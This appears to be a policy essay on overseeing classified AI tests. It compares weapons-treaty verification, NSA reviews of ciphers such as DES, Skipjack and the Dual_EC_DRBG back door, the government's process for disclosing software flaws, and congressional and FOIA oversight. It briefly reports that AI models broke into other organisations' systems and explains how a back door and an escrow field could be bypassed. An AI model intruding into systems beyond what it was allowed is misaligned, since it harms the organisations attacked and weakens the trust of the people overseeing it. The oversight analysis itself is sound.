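An agency testing AI models could easily copy this procedure, and how a project would look to a suspicious foreigner is a particularly good question to ask in advance. The review was probably thin, since by July 2007 the group had met four times and considered hundreds of projects, an average of at least 50 per meeting. Its chairman was the department's own deputy secretary. Tucker had already warned against letting departments judge their own compliance, because their lawyers may come under pressure to find a loophole.

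Battelle's position was even more awkward. The company had tested the bomblet and was going to make the anthrax strain. It carried out the department's first assessment of bioterrorism risks, which helped determine what research the centre needed, and in December 2006 it won the contract to run the centre. The next year it created the council of outside scientists that reviews the centre's work. The council could raise concerns but had no authority to recommend changes.

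### Yearly declarations and the talks in 2026

The parties to the convention agreed on yearly declarations in 1986 and expanded them in 1991. States report their high-security laboratories, their biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories and any past weapons work. They last changed the forms in 2011, according to a UN transcript of a session in August 2025. The declarations are voluntary in practice, since a state that sends nothing suffers no penalty. Other governments can read them, but the public can do so only if the state that wrote them consents, as UNODA's *CBM statistics* (2024) explains. (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office.)

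The convention has 189 parties, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The share of members sending a declaration each year first passed half in the early 2020s. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (2024) still lists low participation among the system's problems, along with doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate. The Soviet Union submitted declarations from the beginning but left out its weapons programme. The United States has published its declarations since 2010. They contain a good deal of information about the biodefence centre, but readers cannot tell from them whether a classified project is missing. According to a working paper issued by the UN (2024), the declarations "do not constitute verification".

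Without inspections, accusations are hard to disprove. In 2022 Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons. Ukraine and the United States denied it and said they were public health laboratories. Russia asked the Security Council for an investigation, but only China voted with it.

That year the parties also set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. Progress has been slow. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the parties could not agree on the meeting's programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). The working group did better. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily accounts by an observer in Geneva, records that by the end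 of the August 2026 session delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text of the group's report.

The percentage overstates progress, because each agreement counts only if delegates accept the whole report, which any one country can block. Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the part on verification. The last session is due from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. The draft proposes a further working group to discuss verification, so even agreement in December would not establish inspections. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that began the process, warned on his last working day in Geneva that it "risks imploding" without agreement.

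### Limits on protective work with chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also permits protective work, as long as the types and quantities of chemicals fit a permitted purpose. Its drafters added fixed limits and a body of inspectors. The strictest limits apply to a short list of highly dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents, that have few peaceful uses.

| | Biological convention | Chemical convention |
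|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Whatever the protective or peaceful purpose justifies | The same test, and no more than one tonne of the listed chemicals per state for all permitted purposes |
| Place | Any laboratory | Mainly one small plant; one other site may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes |
| Reporting | Yearly declarations without a penalty for sending none | Compulsory yearly declarations |
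| Inspection | None | Regular visits to declared sites, and inspections elsewhere if another state demands one |

A medical or research laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of the listed chemicals in a year does not have to declare them. The exemption does not cover protective work, so a defence laboratory has to declare even smaller amounts. The drafters evidently wanted fuller disclosure from governments that say they study weapons for defence than from medical researchers. A similar rule for AI would require an intelligence agency to report every test of a reduced-safeguard model, however small, but would exempt universities.

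Inspectors also need a way to do their job without learning secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. If one state demands an inspection of another's site, the host can cover sensitive equipment, put away papers and log off its computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, and it can ask the inspectors to enter only some buildings, which they choose at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. They might then confirm that a missile factory contains no nerve agent while learning very little about the missiles.

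Shielding of this kind would have answered only part of the American objection to the biological protocol, because inspectors at Battelle would not have needed to see every document. A chemist can test a sample for a short list of banned substances, but a laboratory may keep the same anthrax bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Inspectors would have had to ask what the experiment was for, and the answer might have revealed the weakness that the laboratory wanted to hide.

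The chemical inspections also have gaps. As far as is publicly known, no state has ever demanded one at a suspected site, perhaps because an accuser who found nothing would look foolish and could expect a demand in return. The 1998 US law that implements the convention also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. If other countries did the same, a government hiding a violation could refuse on the same grounds as one protecting legitimate secrets.

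## The NSA as reviewer of civilian cryptography

Secret reviewers can have an interest in the result, as Battelle did in American biodefence. The NSA has had this conflict of interest in civilian cryptography since the 1970s, because it helps choose the ciphers that protect other people's messages while also trying to read foreign messages. Three of its reviews became public in enough detail to judge, and they had very different outcomes.

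### The Data Encryption Standard

In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, invited proposals for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. It got few replies and asked again in August 1974. IBM offered a design based on its earlier cipher, Lucifer, and the bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate it.

A cipher scrambles a message under the control of a key, a string of bits (ones and zeros). Anyone can eventually read the message by trying every possible key, but each extra bit doubles the number of keys. Lucifer's key had 128 bits, while the key of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) had only 56, which allows about 72 million billion keys (2⁵⁶). IBM had also changed the S-boxes, the tables that replace one group of bits with another, and nobody explained why. Critics suspected that the NSA wanted a key short enough for its computers to find by trying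 every possibility, and that it had hidden a weakness in the tables.

In August 1976 the bureau held a workshop on guessing the cipher's keys. Its officials estimated that their existing machines would need 17,000 years to try every key. Most participants thought that someone could build a special machine for $10 million to $12 million that would do it in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could finish in a day. At a second workshop, which the report by Branstad, Gait and Katzke dates to September 1976, experts examined the mathematics. They found the cipher sound but complained that IBM would not share all the design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had revealed something sensitive, which the agency had asked it not to discuss publicly.

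The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence then carried out a classified study and published an *Unclassified Summary* (1978). The committee concluded that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. Most of the scientists consulted thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years. Readers had to take these findings on trust, because the committee did not reveal what the NSA's tests had found.

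The answer emerged around 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. In this method, an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. If the S-boxes turn one difference into another more often than chance would, the attacker can work out part of the key. The S-boxes in DES resisted this method surprisingly well, and random S-boxes would have made the cipher much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that his team had known of the attack 20 years earlier and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, since the method worked against many other ciphers.

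The change that looked most like sabotage had therefore strengthened the cipher. It is less clear how much credit belongs to the NSA and how much to IBM, which also knew of the attack.

The critics had a better case about the key length. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. That left 1/256 as many possible keys as 64 bits. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report of NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten wrote that he knew of no technical reason for the cut and noted that a 64-bit version would have run just as fast. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The scientists' estimate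 of five to ten years had been reasonable, but NIST did not withdraw the standard until the mid-2000s.

The NSA had helped to protect DES against attacks faster than trying every key, but the cipher remained open to anyone who could afford enough hardware to try them all. In 1977 that probably meant very few organisations besides the NSA. If the agency had announced that it had made the cipher stronger, the statement would have been true but would have omitted the weakness that concerned its critics.

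### Skipjack

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and officials persuaded AT&T to use it instead. The chip contained a new, secret cipher called Skipjack, with an 80-bit key. At the start of each call, the chip sent a "Law Enforcement Access Field", which contained an encrypted copy of that call's key. Two government bodies would each keep half of the number that unlocked this copy, and would release the halves to police who had legal authority for a wiretap.

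President Clinton promised that outside experts would examine the cipher and publicly report their findings. NIST invited eleven, on condition that they got security clearances and did not reveal how the cipher worked. Six declined, and the other five met NSA staff for three days in June 1993 and three more in July, doing some work separately in between.

In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, the panel (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) found the cipher strong. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, which gave it 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, guessing a Skipjack key would cost as much after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years as guessing a DES key did in 1993. The panel also found no significant risk that a shortcut could break the cipher, and concluded that it would stay strong even if its design became public.

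The five reviewers acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken many person-years, so they mostly studied how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran some tests of their own at the NSA, with help from its staff. Two of the reviewers had awkward connections. David Maher worked for AT&T, which was selling the device, and Walter Tuchman had led the IBM team behind DES. Even so, their verdict has held up. Soon after the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, cryptographers found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but no shortcut against the full cipher is publicly known.

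The president had offered the reviewers access only to the cipher's details. They knew that a call's security also depended on the rest of the system, and began to look at the access field and how keys were stored. But the government was still designing some of these parts, so they left them for a later report.

The next year, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the access field. The NSA had given him a sample card that used the same system and had agreed that he could publish his results. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains that the field had 128 bits: 32 for the chip's serial number, 80 for the encrypted key and 16 for a checksum, a short number calculated from other data so that errors show up. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call without a valid field, but it could not check the other chip's serial number or encrypted key,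 so it relied on the checksum.

A 16-bit checksum has only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values. Someone feeding made-up fields into their own chip would need about that many attempts to find one it accepted. The call would then have Skipjack's full protection, but police who opened the field would find nothing useful.

The flaw did not expose anyone's calls. NIST (1994) replied that the system had met its basic objective of giving users secure communications while letting law enforcement use lawful wiretaps. That was true for users who did not try to evade the access field, but a criminal who feared a wiretap had good reason to try. Blaze's result also undermined one reason for secrecy. The reviewers had accepted that Skipjack must stay classified partly because anyone who knew the design could build devices that evaded the access field, but Blaze had evaded it without knowing the design.

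Clipper faded away, and Blaze thinks it would have failed anyway, because it needed expensive hardware when software could encrypt almost for free. The five reviewers had answered their question correctly, but that question did not cover the worst problem. Similarly, cleared experts could correctly approve the questions in a secret AI test without knowing who else received the results.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

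Computers make keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys without attacking the cipher. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways of generating them. The NSA had contributed one called Dual_EC_DRBG, which uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians can multiply such a point by a whole number to get another point, but working backwards to find the number is extremely hard. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, and in simplified form each step is

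output = *x*(*sQ*), without its first 16 bits

next *s* = *x*(*sP*)

where *x* is the first coordinate of a point. An eavesdropper who sees the output normally cannot find *s*. But suppose that whoever chose the points had arranged them so that *P* = *dQ*, and kept the number *d*. Then

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

Someone who knows *d* can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, multiply each candidate for *sQ* by *d*, and check which result predicts the next output. They can predict everything the generator produces afterwards.

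Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed this publicly in August 2007, but members of the industry committee that first drafted the method had known of the possibility since 2005. In October 2004, NIST's staff had asked where the points came from. According to Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who took part in the 2014 review, the answer was that the NSA had told people not to talk about it.

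Another warning came in 2006, when researchers showed that the output was slightly uneven, a serious fault in a random-number generator. The obvious fix was to discard more bits, which would also have made the back door impractical. With 128 bits missing, for example, the owner of *d* would have to try 2¹²⁸ possibilities instead of 65,536. The NSA argued that no fix was needed, and NIST accepted this. NIST also let users generate their own points, but a product still had to include the NSA's points to get official validation.

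In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One described a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it withdrew its support for the algorithm, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

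| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Whoever chose *P* and *Q* could have kept a back door | Proved mathematically |
| The NSA provided the points | The 2014 reviewers treat this as established |
| The NSA had a programme to weaken commercial encryption | Leaked documents describe one |
| The NSA kept *d* for these points | Inferred; nobody outside has publicly shown that they have seen it |
| NIST knowingly helped | Not shown; the reviewers lacked some of the original documents |

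Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another of the reviewers, saw no clear sign of a deliberate attempt to weaken the method. Felten's view is more convincing, though it is still an inference. The NSA told NIST that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way. It could have generated new ones in public with very little effort, so its failure to do so looks like a refusal to allow an easy check.

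The danger came from others as well as the NSA. In 2015 the network company Juniper discovered that an intruder had tampered with the software in its firewalls. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own *Q*, and the intruder had replaced that *Q* with another, presumably after choosing a matching *d*.

### NIST's dependence on the NSA

NIST asked its outside advisers for the 2014 review because cryptographers feared that someone had deliberately weakened one of its standards. Seven experts wrote separate reports. They found that NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves when it adopted Dual_EC_DRBG, so it deferred to the NSA, which had many. NIST's staff were frank about this, but nobody from the NSA came to the main meeting, and the NSA was still checking its correspondence with NIST before releasing it. The experts therefore relied largely on NIST's account.

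A NIST employee said the institute had asked itself whether a cryptographic method had a back door, when it should have asked whether to adopt a method that could have one. A company that gives the NSA a model with reduced safeguards could likewise ask what the agreement allows instead of what officials intend.

NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly and be able to reject the NSA's advice. Lipner suggested that if the NSA makes a classified evaluation of a standard, NIST should publish an unclassified one with consistent results. The reviewers also praised NIST's open competitions. In the best known of these, cryptographers from many countries proposed and attacked candidates to replace DES, and in 2001 NIST adopted a Belgian design as the Advanced Encryption Standard. Anyone could examine the candidates publicly,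 although the NSA could also examine them in secret. NIST reported back to the committee on its recommendations in February 2015 (NIST, 2015).

Executive Order 14409 has the NSA decide and the civilian institute advise on frontier models, the reverse of what the committee wanted. A company that thinks the NSA's judgement reflects the agency's interest in hacking has no independent standards body to turn to.

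### How the government decides which flaws to report

The NSA faces the same conflict whenever it finds a flaw in software that Americans use. It kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, reportedly more than five, and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Hackers published the tool in April, and in May others used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals whose computers lacked the fix.

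That November the White House published the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, by which the government decides whether to report a flaw or keep it. An earlier version dated from 2010, but the public had seen little of it. The process works in steps:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, one not publicly known, submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five more to respond.
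3. If they disagree, they discuss the flaw and may take it to the Equities Review Board. The board seeks a consensus and votes if it can't reach one.
4. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to report the flaw, the government tries to tell the manufacturer within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

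Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department. Civilian departments have most of the seats, but the Justice Department's includes the FBI, which also hacks suspects' devices.

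The default is to report a flaw. To keep one secret, the government is supposed to have a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The board weighs this against how widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do and how likely others are to find it. It can also choose an intermediate option, such as telling users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

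The main exception is for agreements with companies or foreign governments. If a firm sells the NSA a way into a phone on condition that the agency keeps it secret, the contract may prevent disclosure even if the board favors it. The process also excludes some weaknesses caused by a badly configured device rather than an error in the product.

The published figures are limited. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, counting only products made or used in the United States. That figure does not show how serious the rest were, or whether the agency had exploited any flaws before disclosing them. After Congress required yearly figures, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had decided to keep secret in earlier years. It did not publish how many it was still keeping secret,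 so outsiders cannot calculate the share it disclosed.

### Flaws found by AI models

The charter does not mention AI, but it applies when the government learns of a flaw, with no exception for flaws that a machine finds. If officials test a model on a practice server where they have planted a known flaw, there is nothing new to report. If a model finds an unknown error in a commercial router while NSA staff watch, then on a plain reading of the charter the agency should submit it to the process. If the model finds only a badly configured government network, the process probably does not apply, though the government has good reason to correct the mistake.

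The government's agreements with developers could complicate the second case. Their nondisclosure terms are not public, but if they cover everything a model produces during a test, an official might argue that they bar the government from warning the router's maker. A developer could avoid this by insisting that the agreement require, or at least permit, disclosure of such flaws.

The public also does not know whether the agencies submitted any of the vulnerabilities that Mythos found on classified systems, or whether flaws from the classified benchmark go through the process. It is unclear how the process fits with the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws.

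The number of flaws could overwhelm a procedure that decides on each one separately. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the American AI policy institute IAPS, dates the first previously unknown flaw found by an AI model to 2024. For most of 2025, reports of such flaws were in single or double digits, but Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. If ten agencies met for only half an hour to discuss each of 500 flaws, the meetings would take 250 hours.

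Officials could deal with this by reporting most flaws automatically and debating only the exceptions. They would also have less to lose by reporting, because a foreign agency with a similar model may soon find a flaw that one commercial model finds in an afternoon. Manufacturers cannot repair flaws they don't know about. A spy agency could object that they already have more flaws than they can repair, so reporting another thousand would not make anyone safer at once, but that is a reason to report the most dangerous ones first.

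## Who can oversee a classified test

The public cannot observe a classified test, so it depends on overseers who are cleared to see secret material and do not answer to the people running the test. The main overseers in the United States and Britain were set up to monitor intelligence agencies, and they differ most in what they may disclose afterwards.

| Overseer | What it may see | What it can compel | What it may tell the public |
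|---|---|---|---|
| Congress's intelligence committees | In principle, all significant intelligence activities | Testimony and documents, by subpoena; they also help set budgets | Unclassified findings, unless the full chamber votes to release more |
| The "Gang of Eight" | The most sensitive covert actions | Nothing, as a group | Nothing |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's files and staff | Documents, but not a change of policy | Unclassified reports and summaries |
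| The surveillance court | What the government submits | It can refuse or restrict surveillance | Opinions, once the government declassifies them |
| The US privacy board | Executive-branch records on counter-terrorism | Agency records; it needs the attorney general's help to subpoena anyone else | Unclassified reports |
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | Agency information, unless a minister blocks it | The same | Reports, after the prime minister has removed sensitive passages |

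### Briefing a few members of Congress

By law, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". For the most sensitive covert actions, he may instead brief only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each committee.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, the vice-chairman of the Senate committee, attended a similarly restricted briefing in July 2003 on a secret surveillance programme. Afterwards he wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, which the public saw only after the *New York Times* exposed the programme in December 2005. A senator reviewing the results of an AI test without staff would be in the same position. If an official told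 her that a model had scored 61 against a threshold of 50, she could not tell whether the tasks were hard or the threshold sensible.

Several congressional committees would have to cooperate to trace a model from a safety test to its use in a cyberattack. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, the armed services committees oversee Cyber Command, and the Senate commerce and House science committees oversee the civilian testing centre. The Pentagon must notify the armed services committees of its sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours, but it might not explain in that notice how it found the flaw it used.

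### Inspectors general, judges and the privacy board

An inspector general investigates a department from the inside and reports to both its head and Congress. This can work well. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general confirmed that agency staff had improperly searched computers used by Senate investigators, after the CIA's director had dismissed the accusation. However, the defense secretary can stop his department's inspector general from pursuing a sensitive matter, but must tell Congress why. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

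The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves spying inside the United States, usually after hearing only the government's side. No judge has to approve an AI test, because testing a model does not involve searching anyone's home or messages. Ordinary courts can intervene only if someone harmed by the test sues, which is hard to do when the test is secret.

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to check that counter-terrorism respects people's rights. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democrats, leaving one member. Two of the removed members won a ruling against their removal that May, but an appeals court put it on hold. Unless they are reinstated, restoring the quorum would require the president to nominate new members, who would then examine his own agencies.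 Even a full board might have little role in overseeing AI hacking tests, because its mandate covers counter-terrorism.

### Britain's committee

The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them and Parliament appoints them. The committee oversees MI5, MI6, GCHQ (the British counterpart of the NSA) and some intelligence work in other departments.

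In July 2013, six weeks after Edward Snowden's first leaks, the committee announced that GCHQ had not broken the law by obtaining messages from the NSA, since GCHQ had held a warrant in each case the committee examined. In 2015 a British tribunal found that the arrangement had been unlawful because the public had not known the rules that governed it. It became lawful in December 2014, when the government disclosed a summary of those rules during the case. An overseer of AI tests should ask both whether the testers followed their rules, as the committee did, and whether secret rules are good enough, as the tribunal did.

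The committee has also struggled to get evidence. In 2007 it found no evidence that British agencies had been complicit in American "extraordinary rendition", the secret transfer of prisoners between countries. In 2018 it identified 232 cases in which British officers kept supplying questions for a prisoner after they knew or suspected mistreatment. It ended that inquiry early because the government would not let it interview officers who had been there. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the science department, which was not on the original list of bodies the committee oversees.

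### The phone-records programme

The NSA's collection of Americans' phone records tested almost all of these overseers at once. From May 2006, the surveillance court ordered phone companies to give the agency daily records of their customers' calls. The records listed numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. An analyst with reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism could search for everyone called from that number, everyone those people had called, and everyone that second group had called. If every phone had 75 new contacts, a single search would cover 75 + 75² + 75³ = 427,575 phones.

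Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an investigation. The government argued that everyone's phone records were relevant because the terrorists' calls were somewhere among them. The public could read section 215 but did not know that the government interpreted it this way.

In 2006 the court accepted the argument and set rules for searches, but it didn't issue an opinion explaining why, and none of its judges wrote one until August 2013. The NSA's inspector general reviewed the agency's controls in 2006 and judged them adequate. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton then made the agency ask the court's permission for each search, a requirement that lasted about six months.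 He acted firmly, but almost three years after the violations began and only because the government reported itself. Walton later said that his court was "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information that is provided".

The intelligence committees knew about the programme. The Justice Department prepared classified summaries for every member of Congress before votes to renew section 215, but in 2011 the House committee did not share its copy with members outside the committee, so some of them voted on the law without knowing what it did. Two senators on the intelligence committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, objected but could only hint at why. Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they found out.

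At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent him the question the day before, and Wyden's office invited him afterwards to correct the answer, but he didn't. Members who had followed their briefings knew the answer was false, but the rules on classified information stopped them from saying so publicly. The Senate can vote to publish classified information over the president's objection, but nobody used that procedure.

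On 5 June the *Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Snowden had leaked. Clapper first called his reply the "least untruthful" one he could give, then apologised to the committee for a "clearly erroneous" answer and explained that he had been thinking of a different programme. He could have offered to answer in private, even though, as his defenders point out, he could not have answered truthfully in public without revealing a secret. The offer might have made people suspicious, but it would have done less harm than a denial that a single document could disprove.

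The privacy board had its first full-time chairman only from May 2013, so it can hardly be blamed for missing the programme earlier. In a detailed report in January 2014, it concluded by three votes to two that section 215 did not authorise the collection. It reasoned that records the NSA collected in bulk beforehand could not be relevant to a specific investigation, and that the law let the FBI obtain records, not the NSA. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who had sent money to a Somali group and was not planning an attack. The two dissenters thought the government's legal reading was reasonable, particularly after so many judges had accepted it, and argued that counting foiled plots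 was too narrow a measure of the programme's value.

Ordinary courts could also rule on the programme only after the leak. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone had spied on them. Once the order was public, phone customers could prove that their records had been collected, and in May 2015 an appeals court ruled that section 215 did not authorise the collection. The next month Congress voted to end the bulk programme in November.

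The court's rules and the duty to report violations limited how the NSA used the records, at least from 2009. But none of the official overseers told the public that the programme existed. Snowden did, and the government charged him under the Espionage Act. The programme's legal basis did not survive long once outsiders could argue about it. AI testing has a close parallel to the secret legal interpretation, because the public can read Trump's executive order but not the threshold that determines which models it covers.

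### Congress's questions since August 2026

The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration on 3 August complained of a "black-box" process that might drive customers to Chinese models, and called for a framework in law, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. CyberScoop reported that they also thought it essential for the executive to keep Congress "fully apprised" when it uses powers Congress has delegated, such as export controls.

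Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators also asked in the autumn about the industry's influence on the unpublished framework. Some Republicans have raised questions too. Mike Rounds, who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell wrote on 13 October to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the president's science adviser. They asked for an adequate budget for the testing centre and for independent testing by both federal laboratories and qualified outside testers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

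Members of the House have focused on the companies. On 10 August, a group led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies provided some information, but Casar considered it insufficient, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Ten representatives from both parties later urged House leaders to take up legislation, arguing that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" by companies, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The same objection applies to an agency that chooses what to reveal about its own tests.

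Recipients do not have to answer letters from members of Congress. The Democrats who wrote most of these letters were in the minority and could not issue subpoenas by themselves. They will be able to from January 2027, when they take control of both chambers with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senator Ed Markey has suggested, in jest, that there will be many subpoenas.

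The inquiries promised so far cover AI companies, chip exports, the use of AI for surveillance, and the White House's ties with industry. Lau and colleagues do not list the classified benchmark among them, though an inquiry into ties with industry could easily cover the framework. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. A single committee that could question the NSA, Cyber Command and the testing centre together would be the best way to find out whether they pass test results to one another. Its members would be as helpless as Rockefeller was unless they had cleared staff who understand AI.

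Subpoenas are also slow when the administration resists. In April 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, who did not testify until June 2021. Congress can often get a document faster by withholding money until the agency produces it. The president can veto a spending bill that sets this condition, but he needs a spending bill to keep the government funded.

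### The testing centre and the White House

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff at CAISSI, the civilian testing centre, to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre prominence and money. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

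Both sources were anonymous, and neither claimed that anybody had changed a result. The centre was also already less independent than the agency's description of it as "independent" might suggest. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary serves at the president's pleasure. In April the White House removed its new director after four days, and by November his successor had resigned, leaving the centre with only an acting head. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among those behind the June halt to the centre's reports, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

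The centre's findings may not have mattered much. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the June export controls, but its work had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. No one in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to it. On this view, a line to the White House would be an improvement if the White House used it to listen. But if the arrangement is informal, outsiders can't tell who is instructing whom. If a written rule let the White House read findings but not edit them, staff could cite it when an official asked for a change.

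Congress could put such a rule into law. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to give the centre a legal basis and $20 million a year, twice its present budget. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported. Britain's institute has an estimated six to eight times the centre's current funding.

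### The lawsuit over the framework

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers properly classified documents, but the agency must still release any part it can reasonably separate from the secret material. If a requester sues, the agency usually gives the court a "Vaughn index", which describes each document and the reason for withholding it. The judge may read the documents in private, but judges tend to defer to officials who predict harm to national security.

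Protect Democracy requested records about the White House framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In mid-September it narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the documents naming the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government reached an agreement with the group that month. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of the withheld records.

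| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (secret under another law), 5 (internal deliberation and legal advice) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

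The claim under Exemption 1 is surprising, because in August a White House official described the framework as unclassified. Officials may classify a document after someone has requested it, but only under stricter rules that require a senior official to be involved. If they did so here, a judge might well ask why a text they had discussed with a group of companies now needed protection. If they did not classify it, Exemption 1 does not apply. The government could also have classified only part of the text, in which case it should be able to release the rest.

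Exemption 5 also looks like a weak basis for withholding the framework. It protects officials' freedom to argue before they decide, but courts do not normally let an agency use it to hide rules it has adopted. Three AI companies had also commented on the draft, so the deliberation was not purely internal. The government has a better case for withholding the emails. It argues that the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists, and a list of hospitals and banks with early access to a hacking model would interest thieves.

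The public still learned from this refusal that the framework is seven pages long and that officials were approving trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before they finished it. No court ruling on the exemptions is publicly known.

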